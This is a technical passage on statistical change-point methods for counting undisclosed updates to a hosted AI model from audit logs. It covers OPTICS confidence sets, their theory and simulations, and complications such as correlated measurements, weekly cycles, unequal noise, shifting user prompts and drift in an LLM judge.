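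3. For every rival count $j$, calculate how much worse $k$ predicts each measurement:
$$d_i(k,j) = (y_i - \hat\mu_{k,i})^2 - (y_i - \hat\mu_{j,i})^2.$$
4. Add up the differences, divide by their overall size, and take the largest result over all rivals:
$$T_k = \max_{j \neq k} \frac{\sum_i d_i(k,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i(k,j)^2}}.$$
5. Draw independent standard normal numbers $\zeta_1, \dots, \zeta_m$ and compute
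$$T_k^* = \max_{j \neq k} \frac{\sum_i \zeta_i\, d_i(k,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i(k,j)^2}}.$$
Repeat this many times. The p-value $\hat p_k$ is the share of repeats in which $T_k^*$ exceeds $T_k$.
6. Keep $k$ if $\hat p_k > \alpha$. The confidence set is $C = \{k : \hat p_k > \alpha\}$.

Step 5 is a multiplier bootstrap. The random multipliers remove any consistent advantage of one count over another but preserve the sizes of the differences and the correlations between rival counts, so the values of $T_k^*$ show how large $T_k$ could be by chance.

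In the twelve-day log, with four scores of 0, four of 3 and four of 0, the odd days and the even days both have scores of 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0. This example considers only 1 and 2 as candidate counts. The fit with two changes predicts every even-day score exactly. The fit with one change predicts 0 for the first two even days and 1.5 for the other four, so its squared errors are 0, 0, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25 and 2.25. Since the two-change fit has no error, these are also the differences $d_i(1,2)$. Their sum is 9 and the square root of their summed squares is 4.5, so $T_1 = 2$. With a single rival, $T_1^*$ has a standard normal distribution, which exceeds 2 with probability 0.023. OPTICS rejects one change and returns the confidence set $\{2\}$. Six test days are too few to trust the normal approximation, but the arithmetic is the same for a longer log.

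Lei's version subtracts the average difference before estimating the noise, which would raise $T_1$ above 3 in this example. Sun and Liu leave the average in because both the level and the variance can shift within a log, which makes a variance estimate unreliable. Their denominator is never smaller than Lei's, so their test is more conservative.

The set is most useful when COPSS picks the wrong count. If the update and the rollback both come one day later, COPSS ranks zero changes above the true count of two. With zero added to the candidates, the errors on the even days sum to 12 for no change and 18 for two changes. But the test statistic for two changes is 0.58, well within chance, so OPTICS keeps two in the set. It also keeps zero and one, so the set contains the true count but rules out none of the candidates. In general, when one badly predicted measurement outweighs all the others,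 the ratio in step 4 is close to 1. At 90% confidence, OPTICS never rejects a count whose statistic is below 1.28. So the weakness of COPSS that Pein and Shah identified, one large change on an odd day, cannot eliminate the true count through that one measurement alone.

Squared errors suit changes in the mean. To detect other changes, Sun and Liu first convert each measurement into a quantity whose mean shifts when the change occurs. For changes in variance, for example, they use the logarithm of the squared measurement. When the measurements include extreme values, they replace squared error with the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones.

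### Combining several splits

The set can depend on which measurements OPTICS uses for fitting. Sun and Liu's multiple-split version deals the log into $L$ interleaved series, so that with $L = 2$ one series has measurements 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the other has 2, 4, 6 and so on. It runs OPTICS on each series, which again means fitting on one half and testing on the other. Each candidate then has $L$ p-values $p_1, \dots, p_L$, which the method merges with the Cauchy combination:

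$$Q = \sum_{r=1}^{L} w_r \tan\{(0.5 - p_r)\pi\}, \qquad p = \frac12 - \frac{\arctan Q}{\pi},$$

where the weights $w_r$ add up to 1. With equal weights, p-values of 0.02 and 0.40 combine to 0.039. One small p-value can thus outweigh a moderate one.

The drawback is that each series is shorter. With $L = 2$, a 365-day log leaves about 91 days for each fit, and a four-day episode contributes one day to each.

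### The best predictor and the true count

Lei's guarantee concerns the fitted model that predicts best. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) similarly describes the aim as finding all "nearly optimal" models. An auditor wants the true count, $K$, which may not predict best. If a real change is so small that locating it adds more error than ignoring it, a fit without that change predicts better. Sun and Liu therefore need conditions under which the true count predicts at least nearly as well as the best one.

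Their first theorem describes the test. Let $\delta_{k,j}$ be the expected average of the differences $d_i(k,j)$, given the odd measurements, and let $\sigma_{k,j}^2$ be the expected average of their squares. In long logs, OPTICS keeps $k$ with probability at least about $1-\alpha$ if

$$\max_{j \neq k} \frac{\delta_{k,j}}{\sigma_{k,j}} \le \frac{x_m}{\sqrt{m \log m}}, \qquad x_m \to 0,$$

and almost certainly rejects $k$ if the left-hand side is at least a large multiple of $\log m/\sqrt m$. A count can therefore predict slightly worse than the best and still have the full chance of staying in the set.

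The coverage theorem states that

$$\liminf_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}(K \in C) \ge 1-\alpha$$

if the true count meets the first of those limits. To ensure this, Sun and Liu assume that the measurements are independent, that very large errors are rare, and that $K_{\max}$ is at least $K$. They also assume the following about the changes and the fits:

- **Jump size and spacing.** If $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest jump, and $\lambda$ and $\bar\lambda$ are the shortest and longest segments, then $\lambda \Delta_{\min}^2 / \{K(\log \bar\lambda)^2\}$ must grow without limit.
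- **The largest jump.** $\Delta_{\max}^2$ must be at least of order $(\log\log\bar\lambda)^2 (\log m)^2/(x_m^2 m)$.
- **Accuracy of the fits.** A fit with too many changes must place one close to every real change. A fit with too few must miss at least one real change by a wide margin and predict visibly worse around it.
- **Spacing of the fits.** Any two fitted changes must be at least about $m/\log m$ measurements apart.
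- **Differences between fits.** Somewhere in the log, the predictions for the true count must differ from those for every other count by an amount comparable with $\Delta_{\max}$.

The method does not contradict Hore and Ramdas's proof that no useful upper bound holds for every distribution, because it relies on these assumptions. Their counterexample changes every day by an undetectable amount, which the first assumption rules out. The upper end of an OPTICS set therefore limits the number of changes if every change is large enough and lasts long enough.

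The conditions describe what happens as logs grow, so an auditor can't check them in one log. In the 365-day example with changes after days 80 and 230, the jumps are four and three noise standard deviations, and the ratio in the first condition is about 14. In a log with a jump of three standard deviations that lasts four days before a rollback, the ratio is about 0.7. The theorem is better suited to the first log, but it doesn't specify how large the ratio must be.

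Two of the assumptions, as written, also conflict. The test theorem lets $K_{\max}$ grow in proportion to $\log m$, while the coverage theorem requires $\sqrt{K_{\max}\log K_{\max}}$ to be negligible compared with $\log\log\bar\lambda$. With 1,000 measurements, six candidates and segments of 200, the square root is 3.3 and the double logarithm is 1.7, and the gap widens with more measurements. The conflict looks repairable, since the proof of the test theorem also seems to work for a fixed $K_{\max}$. Pein and Shah think a similar restriction in their own theorem is probably an artefact of the proof.

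### When an extra change barely alters the fit

A more serious problem arises when the method compares $K$ with $K+1$. In the twelve-day log without noise, adding a third change leaves every prediction unchanged, so all the differences between the fits with two and three changes are zero and the test statistic is zero divided by zero. Noise prevents an exact tie, but two fits can still be very close. Sun and Liu's theorems assume that this doesn't happen. The test theorem requires every $\sigma_{k,j}^2$ to stay above a fixed positive number, and the coverage theorem requires the difference between fits described above.

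Suppose the noise has variance 1, the fit with $K$ changes has all the dates right, and the fit with $K+1$ adds a false change inside one segment. Let $R$ be the amount by which the false change lowers the misfit on the odd measurements, which equals the sum of the squared distances between the two fits' predictions. For the best false change in five segments of 100 odd measurements, $R = 7$ is plausible. If that change falls in the middle of a segment, the squared distance is about 0.07 at each of that segment's 100 odd measurements. Sun and Liu's main simulation has squared jumps of 1 to 4, so the two fits differ by far less than the theorem requires.

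The lower limit on the variance fails in the same way. Given the fits, $\sigma_{K+1,K}^2$ is roughly $4R/m$, which is 0.056 for $m = 500$. $R$ grows extremely slowly, so the variance approaches zero as the log gets longer. Lei notes that the variance also shrinks in regression, like $1/n$, if both models are accurate. Lei's theorem avoids the problem by restricting only the standardised differences, without a lower limit on the variance.

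A false change near the end of a segment could alter a few predictions by a lot, but the required spacing between fitted changes rules this out. Sun and Liu's proofs also assume that the fits are nested, meaning a fit with more changes keeps all the dates of a fit with fewer. Binary segmentation guarantees nesting, but exact search does not, because the best three dates may not include the best two.

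The method may still work where the theorem doesn't apply. Since the true level is constant within the segment, the false change raises the expected total squared error on the even measurements by exactly $R$. The random part of the difference has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt R$. The statistic for $K+1$ against $K$ is therefore roughly

$$\frac{R}{2\sqrt R} + Z = \frac{\sqrt R}{2} + Z,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. For $K$ against $K+1$ it is roughly $-\sqrt R/2 + Z$. The true count starts with an advantage, so a false extra change will seldom cause OPTICS to reject it. This supports the claimed coverage when the fits have the dates right.

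But the same calculation shows that OPTICS has little power to exclude counts that are too high. With $R = 7$, the statistic for $K+1$ is about $1.3 + Z$. At 90% confidence, the threshold is 1.28 with one competing count and about 2.0 with five independent ones, so OPTICS would keep $K+1$ in roughly half to three-quarters of logs. More data hardly helps, because $R$ grows only like $\log\log n$. Pein and Shah show, however, that the gain from two false changes grows like $\log n$.

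A missed real change is much easier to detect. In the 365-day example with changes after days 80 and 230, the best fit with one change misses the second, a rise of three standard deviations. The statistic comparing one change with two is about 7, and it would grow in proportion to the square root of the log's length. OPTICS would almost certainly exclude a count of one but might well return $\{2, 3\}$ or $\{2, 3, 4\}$. The auditor could say that the provider's list of two changes is compatible with the log, but not that it is complete.

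Sun and Liu's theorem on the size of the set has the same asymmetry. It states that, in long logs,

$$|C| \le K_{\max} - |B_1| - |B_2|$$

with probability approaching 1. $B_1$ contains the counts below $K$ whose missed jumps, squared and added up, are at least of order $\Delta_{\max}^2\sqrt{m\log m}/\lambda$. $B_2$ contains the counts above $K$ whose fits lose at least an amount of order $\Delta_{\max}^2\sqrt{m \log m}$, through missed real changes or by following noise. If the jumps have a fixed size and every segment grows with the log, $B_1$ eventually contains every count below $K$. But a fit that has found all the real changes gains far too little from noise to enter $B_2$. The theorem then allows every count from $K$ to $K_{\max}$ to stay in the set.

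### Coverage in simulations

Sun and Liu's main simulation uses 1,000 measurements with changes after measurements 200, 400, 600 and 800. The level alternates between $A$ and $-A$, so each jump is $2A$. The noise follows Student's $t$ distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which produces slightly more extreme values than a normal distribution, and its standard deviation is 1.12. The six candidates are the whole numbers from 1 up to $\log 500$, about 6.2. The nominal coverage is 90%, and each setting has 100 runs.

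For comparison, Sun and Liu took point estimates from COPSS, SMUCE and FDRSeg, which limits the expected share of false changes among those it reports. They also made a set from each estimate by adding the counts one above and one below it, but these sets have no coverage guarantee. The table gives the share of runs in which each estimate matched the true count or each set contained it, with the average size of the OPTICS sets in brackets. COPSS uses exact search here.

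| Method | Jump 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTICS, exact search | 89% (4.4) | 92% (4.2) | 97% (3.9) | 98% (2.8) | 99% (2.8) |
| OPTICS, binary segmentation | 72% (4.0) | 82% (4.1) | 89% (3.5) | 86% (2.9) | 80% (2.8) |
| COPSS plus or minus one | 38% | 45% | 80% | 88% | 97% |
| SMUCE plus or minus one | 28% | 62% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| FDRSeg plus or minus one | 69% | 64% | 59% | 58% | 61% |
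| COPSS estimate alone | 18% | 33% | 57% | 77% | 85% |
| SMUCE estimate alone | 7% | 30% | 58% | 81% | 89% |
| FDRSeg estimate alone | 39% | 45% | 44% | 43% | 38% |

With exact search, OPTICS reaches its nominal coverage in every column, allowing for a standard error of about three percentage points with 100 runs. Its sets shrink as the jumps grow. For the largest jumps, the average size of 2.8 is consistent with OPTICS excluding one, two and three changes and usually keeping four, five and six.

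The weak-jump results are less impressive because there are only six candidate counts, so a large set can easily contain the true one by chance. Random sets averaging 4.4 values would contain the true count 73% of the time, compared with 89% for OPTICS. With binary segmentation, OPTICS covered the true count 72% of the time, compared with 67% for random sets of matching average size. The advantage is much clearer for the largest jumps, where OPTICS with exact search reached 99% coverage and random sets averaging 2.8 values would reach 47%.

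Set size also complicates the comparison with the other methods. The plus-or-minus-one sets always have three values, and the OPTICS sets had about 50% more when the jumps were weakest. At a jump of 1.5, SMUCE plus or minus one covered the true count in 94% of runs, while OPTICS covered it in 97% with 3.9 values. In the same simulation with normal noise, SMUCE's estimate alone was right in 92% of runs at a jump of 1.5 and in every run at the two larger jumps. OPTICS with exact search covered 98 to 100% with about 2.5 values. An auditor with normal noise and large, lasting changes would learn more from SMUCE's single number.

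Noise in an audit log may not be normal, and FDRSeg relies on thresholds for normal noise. At the four larger jumps, coverage of its plus-or-minus-one sets fell from 96–99% to 58–64% when the noise followed the $t$ distribution. In a harsher test, with noise so extreme that its mean is undefined, the Huber version of OPTICS with exact search produced sets of about three values that covered the true count 92–97% of the time. The ordinary version's sets covered it at least 99% of the time but contained more than four values.

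The search method affects coverage more than the table alone shows. Binary segmentation's coverage fell from 89% to 80% as the jump grew from 1.5 to 2.0, although larger changes should make counting easier. Sun and Liu attribute its poor performance to inaccurate dates, which violate the condition on the fits. In a separate simulation with normal noise, its coverage was also lower in longer logs, at 88% with 400 measurements and 74% with 1,600. Combining several splits raised the 74% to 87%. With exact search, a single split already covered 99 to 100% at every length, and multiple splits mainly enlarged the sets in the shortest logs, from 2.20 to 3.45 values.

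Coverage was also lower when each measurement had five components, for example when an auditor logs five features of each day's replies. With exact search, coverage was 73% at a jump of 1.0, 78% at 1.5 and 97% at 2.0. At 1.5, coverage was 85% with COPSS plus or minus one. OPTICS also had low coverage for changes in the correlations between components, which Sun and Liu searched for with wild binary segmentation. Its coverage was 57 to 70% with sets of 4.3 to 5.3 values, lower than random sets of the same sizes would achieve. Sun and Liu suggest that their measure of error may not suit this kind of change.

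All four changes in the main simulation come after even-numbered measurements, which is the easy case for squared-error prediction. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether OPTICS keeps its coverage when providers' updates also come after odd-numbered measurements. The simulated measurements are also independent, and Sun and Liu propose a separate version of OPTICS for dependent data.

### The missing zero

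As published, OPTICS considers only counts of one or more changes, a fault that matters more to an auditor than to most other users. Its confidence set can therefore never contain zero, and the set is never empty because OPTICS always keeps the count with the lowest prediction error. If an auditor ran it on 100 endpoints that never changed, all 100 sets would wrongly imply at least one change.

Adding zero to the candidate counts is easy, since a fit with no change is the mean of the odd measurements. Pein and Shah include it in their cross-validation. But Sun and Liu's coverage theorem depends on the sizes of the smallest and largest jumps, which do not exist when $K = 0$, and none of their simulations has an unchanged log. An auditor should therefore simulate unchanged logs with realistic noise before relying on the version that includes zero.

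An auditor who only needs to show that a provider's list is too short can use an earlier, one-sided method. Chen and colleagues test zero changes first, then one, then two, and stop at the first count they cannot reject. They compare each count only with larger ones, so the result is a lower bound on $K$. Their theorem for long logs requires a condition on the fits but does not state a minimum jump size. They show that the condition holds automatically when an unchanged log is compared with a fit that has one false change.

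Their simulations used 1,000 measurements, 25 or 35 changes and $t$-distributed noise with 5 degrees of freedom. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the bound was too high in 5.0 to 5.5% of runs. SMUCE, whose guarantee assumes normal noise, counted too many changes in 64 to 66% of runs. The one-sided method still assumes independent measurements, but it does not try to exclude counts that are too high, which is the part of the problem OPTICS handles worst.

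### The largest candidate and gaps in the set

The choice of $K_{\max}$ is an assumption about the provider. The usual rule of $\log m$ allows at most five changes in a one-year daily log. The moving name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months, which could mean nine changes. The rule would also allow at most five for a daily log over that period, so the confidence set could not contain nine.

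Pein and Shah suggest raising the largest candidate count, $K_{\max}$, until the prediction error has clearly passed a minimum. This is a sensible way to search, but it chooses $K_{\max}$ from the same data. Sun and Liu's theorem instead assumes in advance that the range contains $K$. If an OPTICS set includes $K_{\max}$, the auditor should extend the range rather than report $K_{\max}$ as an upper bound. Because OPTICS excludes high counts only weakly, the upper end of the set may keep rising as the range grows.

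Sun and Liu's application appears to show this. They looked for changes along the genome in genetic measurements at 2,215 positions from ten people with bladder tumours. Eight of the ten individual confidence sets include 22, the largest value in any of them. The joint analysis of all ten people gave the set $\{10, 13, 16, 19, 22\}$.

Every value in these sets is one of 4, 7, 10, 13, 16, 19 and 22, so Sun and Liu seem to have tested only every third count. If so, the joint set excludes 11 and 12 because they never tested those counts. Coverage requires the true count to be among the candidates, so skipping counts is unsafe for an audit.

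One person's set is $\{7, 10, 19, 22\}$. The spacing of the candidates cannot explain why it omits 13 and 16, since both appear in other people's sets. Such gaps can occur because OPTICS tests each count separately, and a fit with 13 changes may happen to predict worse than fits with 10 or 19. The auditor can fill the gaps and report the range from 7 to 22. Adding values never lowers coverage, and a range is easier to explain than a list with gaps.

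Sun and Liu support these results by showing that the ten sets resemble one another more than randomly drawn sets do. This is weak evidence of coverage, since nobody knows the true number of changes in the tumour data and ten similar sets can all be wrong. The comparison also favours OPTICS, because the random sets could contain any count in the range, while the OPTICS sets use only every third count and most of them contain 22.

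To give a single number, Sun and Liu take the smallest value in the set, which was 10 in the joint analysis. If the set has its stated coverage, this number exceeds $K$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so an auditor could use it as a lower bound. The largest value is at least $K$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, but only if $K_{\max}$ was high enough and no real change was too small or too brief to show up in the fits.

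## What if the logs are correlated, seasonal or unevenly measured?

OPTICS, like most methods for counting changes, assumes independent measurements. CLOCC, the distribution-free lower bound, needs measurements that are exchangeable within each segment. Logs of AI systems often violate both assumptions. These violations usually make the count too high, so an auditor might accuse a provider of updates that never happened, but some violations hide real updates.

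### Why neighbouring measurements are alike

Willison (2025) quotes a finding from Thinking Machines Lab that hosted models answer the same request differently mainly because server load varies, which changes how many requests are processed in each batch. Load rises and falls over hours, so two requests sent minutes apart usually run under similar conditions. The same is true if requests are routed to one group of processors for a while and then to another.

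Suzuki (2026) isolated the effect of batching in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* by running an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on one machine. Eight senders submitted 70 long prompts at the same time, five times over. With a setting that makes outputs independent of batching, every repeat was identical, but the run took 18% longer. Without it, the output varied for 58 of the 70 prompts, and the model's verdict changed for 5 of those.

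Suzuki also sent the same prompts to 14 commercial deployments, five times on each of two consecutive days. Two gemini-3.8-flash outputs for the same prompt differed with probability 0.01 to 0.09 within a day and 0.18 to 0.52 between days, though the model name hadn't changed. Two days of data can't show whether the cause was a temporary condition or a lasting change. In either case, five replies from one day contain less information than five independent replies.

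Correlation between requests affects the permutation test that Chauvin and colleagues apply to log probabilities. If an auditor sends ten requests in one burst each day, the test compares the difference between two bursts with the much smaller variation within them, so it reports changes too often. Spreading the requests over the day makes false reports less likely.

### What a correlation of 0.5 does to the count

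The simplest model of a correlated log is the first-order autoregressive series,

$$X_t - \mu = \phi\,(X_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the long-term level, the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent noise, and $\phi$ is the correlation between neighbouring days. Days that are $h$ apart have correlation $\phi^h$. With $\phi = 0.5$, the correlations are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on.

If each measurement has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $m$ independent ones has variance $\sigma^2/m$. For a correlated series, the variance of a long average is close to $\tau^2/m$, where $\tau^2$ is the long-run variance. *Moving sum procedure for change point detection under piecewise linearity* (2022) gives the formula

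$$\tau^2 = \sigma^2 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{\infty} \Gamma(h),$$

where $\Gamma(h)$ is the covariance between measurements $h$ days apart. For $\phi = 0.5$,

$$\tau^2 = \sigma^2\left\{1 + 2\,(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots)\right\} = 3\sigma^2.$$

The variance of an average over a long period is therefore three times what it would be if the measurements were independent. The factor is 2.4 for an average over a week and 2.9 for one over a month.

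If an auditor ignores the correlation and compares two long stretches on either side of a known date, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 26% of the time. Penalised methods also count too many changes. A false change between long stretches lowers the misfit about three times as much as it would with independent data, so the BIC penalty of 11.8 for a 365-day log is only as strict as a penalty of 3.9 would normally be. That is close to the AIC penalty, with which these methods usually find changes in a year when nothing happened.

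Estimating the noise from the differences between consecutive days raises the false-alarm rate further, to 42%. Correlated neighbours differ less, so the estimated variance is $(1-\phi)\sigma^2$, which is half the true value when $\phi = 0.5$. The long-run variance is six times that estimate.

CLOCC also loses its finite-sample guarantee, because Assumption 1 of Hore and Ramdas allows equal correlation between all pairs of measurements in a segment but not stronger correlation between neighbours. Shuffling a log with that stronger correlation makes neighbouring values differ more than they did in the original, so the p-values can be too small and the lower bound too high. The rank version of LBD has the same problem because it also relies on random order.

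### Allowing for correlation

The most direct fix is to replace $\sigma$ with an estimate of $\tau$. *Multiscale change point detection for dependent data* (2018) does this for SMUCE and proves that the probability of estimating the correct number of changes approaches 1 as the log grows. Because this guarantee is only asymptotic, SMUCE's exact limit on overcounting no longer applies. Shifts also become harder to detect. At $\phi = 0.5$, the smallest shift that LBD can reliably find between two 30-day stretches rises from 1.4 to about 2.4 noise standard deviations.

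Estimating $\tau$ is difficult because the auditor doesn't know where the changes are. As *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence* (2020) points out, change-points can be mistaken for the natural fluctuations of a correlated series, and those fluctuations can be mistaken for change-points. The method may miss a real update that inflates the estimate of $\tau$, and it reports false changes if the estimate is too low.

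Methods designed for correlated data can still fail when the correlation is strong. *Fast and Optimal Inference for Change Points in Piecewise Polynomials via Differencing* (2023) reports that coverage broke down in series with $\phi$ between 0.8 and 0.9 because the estimate of $\tau$ was too low. In simulations for *Two-stage data segmentation permitting multiscale change points, heavy tails and dependence* (2019), a light penalty was enough at $\phi = 0.3$, but $\phi = 0.9$ required a heavier one, which would be about five times as large for a 365-day log. The version of SMUCE for dependent data missed frequent jumps at both levels of correlation.

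Thinning the log avoids estimating $\tau$. If the auditor keeps only every fifth day, a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive days falls to 0.03, but only 73 of 365 days remain, and the variance of their average is 1.8 times that of the full log's average. Averaging loses less information because it uses all the data. If consecutive hourly measurements have a correlation of 0.5, consecutive daily averages have a correlation of only 0.03. Both methods fail if the correlation lasts for weeks, and otherwise they restore CLOCC's guarantee only approximately.

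Sun and Liu extend OPTICS to $m$-dependent data, in which measurements more than $m$ steps apart are independent. They use the multiple-split version with $m+1$ interleaved series, so that the measurements within each series are independent.

They tested this on logs of 1,000 measurements with four changes of 1.5 noise standard deviations. The noise at each point was a scaled sum of $m$ consecutive independent draws, so it was independent for $m = 1$ and had a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours for $m = 2$. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which each method covered or matched the true count, with average set sizes in brackets. The nominal coverage is 90%. OPTICS and COPSS use exact search.

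| Method | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=3$ | $m=5$ | $m=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTICS for dependent data | 99% (2.5) | 100% (2.2) | 100% (2.1) | 100% (2.2) | 94% (2.2) |
| Ordinary OPTICS | 99% (2.5) | 25% (3.6) | 27% (3.4) | 1% (1.8) | 0% (1.4) |
| COPSS estimate | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SMUCE estimate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary OPTICS returned its smallest confidence sets in the setting where none of them contained the true number of changes. This is probably because neighbouring measurements have correlated noise, so a false change that fits the noise in the odd-numbered measurements also improves predictions for the even-numbered ones.

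The dependent version does much better, but it needs a lot of data. If dependence lasts up to six days ($m = 6$), a 365-day log splits into seven series of about 52 days, leaving 26 for each fit. A four-day episode contributes one day to each of four series and none to the other three. The auditor also has to choose $m$, and an autoregressive series is never exactly $m$-dependent. With binary segmentation, the dependent version's confidence sets contained the true count in only 78 to 86% of runs. Sun and Liu don't state a separate coverage theorem for the dependent version.

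### Daily and weekly cycles

A busy provider might save computing power during working hours in ways that lower the quality of answers. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for cycles in a pinned version of GPT-4o. From August to October 2025, they sent it the same physics problem ten times every three hours and scored the answers from 0 to 1. They found six significant frequencies and no long-term drift. By their calculation, the frequencies explain 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and produce a swing of 0.139.

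The evidence for these cycles is weak. Tschisgale and Wulff tested each of 87 frequencies at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, so about four would pass by chance. The averages also varied little more than they would have without a cycle. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of about 0.0068 with no cycle, and the paper's figures imply a total variance of about 0.0069. In a five-day test of GPT-4.1, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found faster responses at the weekend but otherwise fairly stable results.

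If a log has a weekly cycle, most of the changes counted can come from that cycle. Suppose 90% of answers follow the requested format on weekdays and 84% at weekends. The distribution then changes about 104 times a year, even if the provider never updates the model. A lower bound of 20 on $K$ would be correct, but it would not be evidence of any updates.

Probing at the same hour every day removes a daily cycle. The schedule has to be exact, because probes sent every 25 hours would make a daily cycle look like a 25-day one. Weekly averages remove a weekly cycle but reduce a year to 52 values and blur short episodes. A midweek change also gives that week an intermediate average, which CLOCC could count as a second change. The auditor can instead subtract each weekday's usual level and keep all 365 days, but those levels are estimated from the same log, so exact guarantees become approximate.

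### Unequal noise and extreme values

The auditor's own decisions can change the noise level. If the auditor cuts the 100 daily questions to 25 in July to save money, the standard error doubles from 3 to 6 points. LBD's threshold of 4.9 standard errors for short stretches then equals only 2.45 of the new standard errors, which noise alone exceeds in about one comparison in 70.

A single average noise level for the whole year is too high for the quiet months, where the method misses real changes, and too low for the noisy months, where it finds false ones. Pein, Sieling and Munk (2018), in *Heterogeneous Change Point Inference*, show SMUCE making both errors in one simulated series. An auditor who knows how many answers each day's score is based on can instead use each day's own standard error.

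For unknown causes, Pein and colleagues propose H-SMUCE, which estimates the variance separately in every interval it tests. To check whether an interval of $m$ measurements has mean $\mu$, it computes

$$T = \frac{m\,(\bar Y - \mu)^2}{\hat s^2},$$

where $\bar Y$ and $\hat s^2$ are the average and variance within that interval. The thresholds depend on the interval's length, because a variance estimated from a few days is unreliable. For a log of any length, the estimated count satisfies

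$$\mathbb{P}(\hat K > K + 2k) \leq \alpha^{k+1}, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability of counting too many changes is at most 10%, and the probability of overcounting by three or more is at most 1%. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on $K$ with at least 90% confidence, even when the variance is unequal.

The theorem still requires independent, normally distributed noise whose variance changes only when the level does. Cutting the number of questions in July violates the variance condition, although simulations suggest that H-SMUCE also works well in such cases. H-SMUCE also loses some power. For brief changes, the detection theorem requires jumps about 2.8 times as large as the best possible limit for constant noise. CLOCC remains valid under unequal variance, but it treats a change in the noise level as a change-point, so the July cut would count towards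 $K$.

Extreme values are a separate problem, because a method based on squared errors may place a false change on either side of a day spoiled by an outage. Sun and Liu's robust version of OPTICS scores a prediction error $u$ with the Huber loss,

$$\ell_\kappa(u) = \begin{cases} u^2/2 & \text{if } |u| \leq \kappa, \\ \kappa|u| - \kappa^2/2 & \text{if } |u| > \kappa. \end{cases}$$

With $\kappa = 1.5$, the value they used, an error of 10 adds 13.9 to the loss instead of 50. But the predictions are still ordinary averages, so an extreme value can distort the fit. In their test with very heavy tails, the robust version with binary segmentation covered the true count in only 54 to 63% of runs. CLOCC and the rank version of LBD keep their guarantees however heavy the tails are, provided the measurements are exchangeable.

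### Slow drift and missing days

A step model must describe a gradual change as a series of jumps. Suppose the share of correctly formatted answers falls steadily from 90% to 80% over a year, with daily noise of 3 points. With the BIC penalty, the best fit has about three changes, or about five if the auditor halves the noise by asking four times as many questions. An estimated number of changes that keeps rising as the measurements become more precise can therefore be a sign of drift.

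Strictly speaking, the distribution in this example changes every day, so $K = 364$. A lower bound of three is correct but doesn't show that the provider shipped three updates. *Moving sum procedure* avoids the problem by fitting straight lines and counting changes in the line, and *Fast and Optimal Inference* does the same with more general curves. But several small updates in the same direction can look like one trend, which makes the count too low. *Change point analysis with irregular signals* (2024) lets the level vary freely after a change as long as it stays a minimum distance above the starting level. This suits an auditor who wants to know whether behaviour ever departed from its certified level, but it doesn't produce a count.

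Missing days are harmless to most methods if the auditor leaves them out and keeps the true dates of the others. CLOCC's guarantee also holds if a day's score doesn't affect whether that day is missing. But the count excludes any change that the provider makes and reverses during a gap in the logs.

Filling the gap is riskier. Tschisgale and Wulff lost a day of data and inserted the overall mean of the series, which probably did little harm to their search for cycles. In the auditor's log, the underlying rate is 90%, then 70%, then 85%, and the overall mean is 80%. If five days were missing in January, when the rate was 90%, filling them with the mean would create an apparent 10-point drop. Adding change points at the start and end of that drop would lower the misfit by about 50, more than twice the BIC penalty for two changes.

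### When users change what they ask

Suppose a log records ordinary traffic to a helpdesk model that follows the requested format in 70% of answers to tax questions and 95% of other answers. If tax questions rise from 10% of the traffic in March to 50% in April, the share of all answers that follow the format falls from 92.5% to 82.5% without any update. A shift away from tax questions could hide a real decline.

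CLOCC's lower bound may count changes in the users as well as updates to the model. More data doesn't correct this, because the distribution of the logged scores really has changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* adds that users adapt to earlier responses, so the model's own behaviour can alter later prompts. The bound loses its guarantee if this happens or if the mix of prompts changes gradually.

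Fixed probes avoid the problem. If only ordinary traffic is available, the auditor can score each topic separately and combine the scores with constant weights. With weights of 10% for tax and 90% for everything else, the helpdesk scores 92.5% in both months. The weights should be close to the usual mix of topics. If tax counted for half and the log had only 100 questions a day, ten tax questions would determine half of each March score, and the standard error would rise from 2.6 to 7.3 points. Reweighting also does not correct for changes within a topic, such as harder tax questions.

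Separate scores can also reveal changes that an overall score hides. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a decline in quality on only one topic. When the decline was mild, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, but one that tracked each topic separately did.

### When the judge changes

Many logs contain scores from a second language model acting as judge. If the judge's provider updates it, the scores can shift even though the audited system hasn't changed. To distinguish judge updates from changes in the audited system, Li uses anchors, which are fixed items with human ratings that the judge rescores at regular intervals. The audited system doesn't produce these items during monitoring, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings suggests that the judge changed.

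Li's monitor tests this gap with a betting process that starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the gap has moved from its initial average. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Five rating scales and two directions make ten such processes, so the probability of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often the auditor checks.

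A second set of processes tracks the system's own scores. If both sets raise an alarm, the monitor attributes the change to the judge, unless the anchor alarm comes after the system alarm by more than a chosen allowance, measured in items. The table gives results for 200 anchors, with one rescored after every five items and an allowance of up to 300 items. The system or judge changed after item 300 of 1,200.

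| What changed | Result counted | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | False alarm | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Judge replaced by another model version | Judge identified | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge given a stricter prompt | Judge identified | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| System became worse on one topic | System identified | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

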